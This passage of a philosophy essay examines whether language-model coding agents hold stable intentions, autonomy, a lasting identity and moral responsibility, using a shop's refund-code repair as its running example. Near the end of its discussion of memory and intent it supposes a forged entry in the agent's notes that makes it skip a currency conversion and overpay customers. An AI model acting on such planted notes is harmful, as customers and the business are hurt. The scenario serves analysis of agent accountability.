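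Grünbaum concludes that reminders and calendars can't give stable intentions to someone with no internal memory for commitments. On this view, remembering a commitment makes the commitment itself active again, rather than just teaching the person a fact about their past.

One obvious reply is that people also rely on notebooks. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) supports this reply by proving that certain observations can reduce the information an agent needs to represent its history. In its experiments, agents that could see paths through a space needed less memory to learn to perform well. But this result is about information, and Grünbaum accepts that notes can hold information.

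Bratman's account of habit offers a better reply. If people usually keep to their intentions without deliberating, a system might do so because it has learned to continue from its notes. The software agent's notes can also record who wrote them, why, and what remains to be done, which removes much of Shelby's confusion. When the model reads "refunds: to do" and starts work without comparing the repairs again, the decision recorded in its notes and the habit of keeping to it, learned in its weights, together do what a retained intention does.

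Experiments can test whether a given model has the right habit. A tester could interrupt the pence conversion with news of a slightly better repair. An agent with a reasonably stable intention would finish the conversion if the drawbacks of switching outweighed the benefits, but would stop if it learned that the conversion couldn't work. Sen Sharma and colleagues report that models of the size they studied don't robustly persist when they meet obstacles. Larger models with more training on long tasks may do better.

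Most people might notice if a forged entry in their diary conflicted with what they remembered deciding. Once the old text is gone, even a successful software agent may have only the code to compare a forged note with.

### Autonomy, identity and frames of reference

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, also compare a language model with Shelby, but their objection goes beyond memory. They apply three conditions for autonomous agency that Barandiaran helped to formulate in 2009:

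- Individuality: the system produces or sustains itself and so separates itself from its surroundings.
- Normativity: its need to keep itself going gives it standards of success and failure.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its interaction with its surroundings and regulates it by those standards.

Bacteria meet all three conditions, but Barandiaran and Almendros allow that a self-sustaining network of habits could too, so metabolism isn't strictly required. They argue that a language model fails on individuality because people build and maintain it, rather than its own activity. They also argue that it fails on normativity because developers choose what its training rewards, and nothing is at stake for it when a repair goes wrong.

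The model partly fails on asymmetry because a prompt sets it going and it has no internal state. Barandiaran and Almendros consider extending it with memory, planning, self-review, tools and interaction with other agents. These five extensions can make the system more of a source of what it does, because its output changes what it will respond to next. But they don't give it a self to maintain or goals of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros would therefore call the repair a task, their word for work that is an action when a person does it and an operation when a machine does.

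The best reply is that keeping a plan and having goals of one's own are different abilities. A programmer can commit to one way of fixing a fault she doesn't care about. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that the repair still matters to her because of other concerns, such as keeping her job. Bratman's later work offers them some support. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), he argues that the rules of good planning get part of their force from the planner's self-governance. The software agent may therefore function as his theory describes without fitting his full explanation of why those functions matter.

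Barandiaran and Almendros also say that a language model never realises its mistakes unless someone prompts it to. This is out of date for models trained to reason in writing, which can correct themselves partway through an answer. A failed test can also prompt a correction without a person's help.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, ask whether there is a single, lasting thing to call the agent. They require that observers can tell it apart from its surroundings, that it continues through a session and persists from one session to another, and that its descriptions and actions don't contradict each other. They argue that language-model agents do badly on these conditions because the model keeps no state, its output is partly random and highly sensitive to small changes in wording, and it interacts only through text.

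On this view, added memory is only more context, because it never changes the model. Memory can even make the agent harder to identify. If two instances use the same model and partly overlapping notes, it isn't clear whether they are two agents or two views of one system.

The shop example shows that some of these problems can be separated. If ten runs of the agent chose the pence conversion six times and the rounding step four times, that would be evidence against persistence across runs, but each run could still keep to its own choice. The surrounding program can also give each agent a fixed model version, a private set of notes and a log of changes.

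In reply to similar objections, Perrier and Bennett argue that a corporation persists through reliable legal practices and a person persists however we describe her, whereas an agent built on a language model can change with its wording. But the comparison with corporations also supports the objectors. A company keeps many of its commitments in contracts and minutes, so it can honour them after every employee who made them has left. Reliable records and rules might do the same for a software agent. Perrier and Bennett say that how far these problems undermine agency is largely an empirical question, and they recommend measuring an agent's identity before and during use.

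Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) think there is no single answer to where a system's boundary lies. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, they argue that a judgement about agency depends on four prior choices: where the system ends, which causes to consider, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person's stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, if we draw the boundary around the network, it reads the notes from its environment, but if we draw the boundary around the loop with tools, the notes are part of the system's memory.

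Whether the trained network adapts also depends on the standard used. It seems adaptive because it responds differently to different files, but by another standard it never adapts, because it applies the same fixed mapping from text to output throughout the repair.

This explains why some disputes about language-model agents make no progress, but some descriptions are still better than others. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might guide it. Once we fix a frame, many questions have definite answers. Changing "to do" to "done" has the same effect on refunds whether we call the notes memory or environment, but a frame that leaves out the notes makes that effect harder to explain.

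### Prediction, intent and responsibility

A network has the same weights wherever it runs, so it is reasonable to expect its knowledge of programming to stay the same when a company moves it to a program with a shorter context and no notes. But the weights are a poor guide to whether it will finish the pence conversion after the move. To predict that, the company has to consider the whole loop and find out which parts of the plan will still be available. Someone who calls the network the agent may overlook this and expect it to behave the same way everywhere.

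Attributing intent to a model requires more care than predicting its behaviour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or forms of agency that people attribute to them. It discusses Grindrod's argument that a model's words can refer to things in the world because the model uses a mapping between its internal states and those things. According to the overview, even if Grindrod is right, the argument doesn't settle whether the model does this intentionally.

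The coding experiments support the narrower claim that a model can represent its next operation in advance and that this representation guides what it writes. In that sense, the software agent may intend to convert the refund code. If a false note makes the agent skip the conversion and overpay customers, it doesn't follow that the agent intends to overpay them, since overpaying is not part of its plan.

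Better memory may not settle whether a system is responsible for its actions. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, argues that no agent built on reinforcement learning can be truly responsible for what it does. Designers or biology fix its reward function in advance, and that function determines what the agent seeks for its own sake. If the agent acts knowingly and competently, it can't choose against the function. It also can't learn a different one, because the reward function defines success in learning.

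Adding notes or recurrence would not affect this argument. The argument would also imply that people are not responsible for their actions if their brains work in the same way, which Sripada calls an open empirical question. Anyone more confident that people are responsible than that the argument is sound could treat this implication as a reason to reject the argument.

The shop still has to find out why a customer received £1,999. By examining the whole loop, it can ask who changed the entry in the notes, who gave that person access, and who let the new code go live without a refund test. If it treats the network as the only agent, it may look for a defect in the weights and find none.
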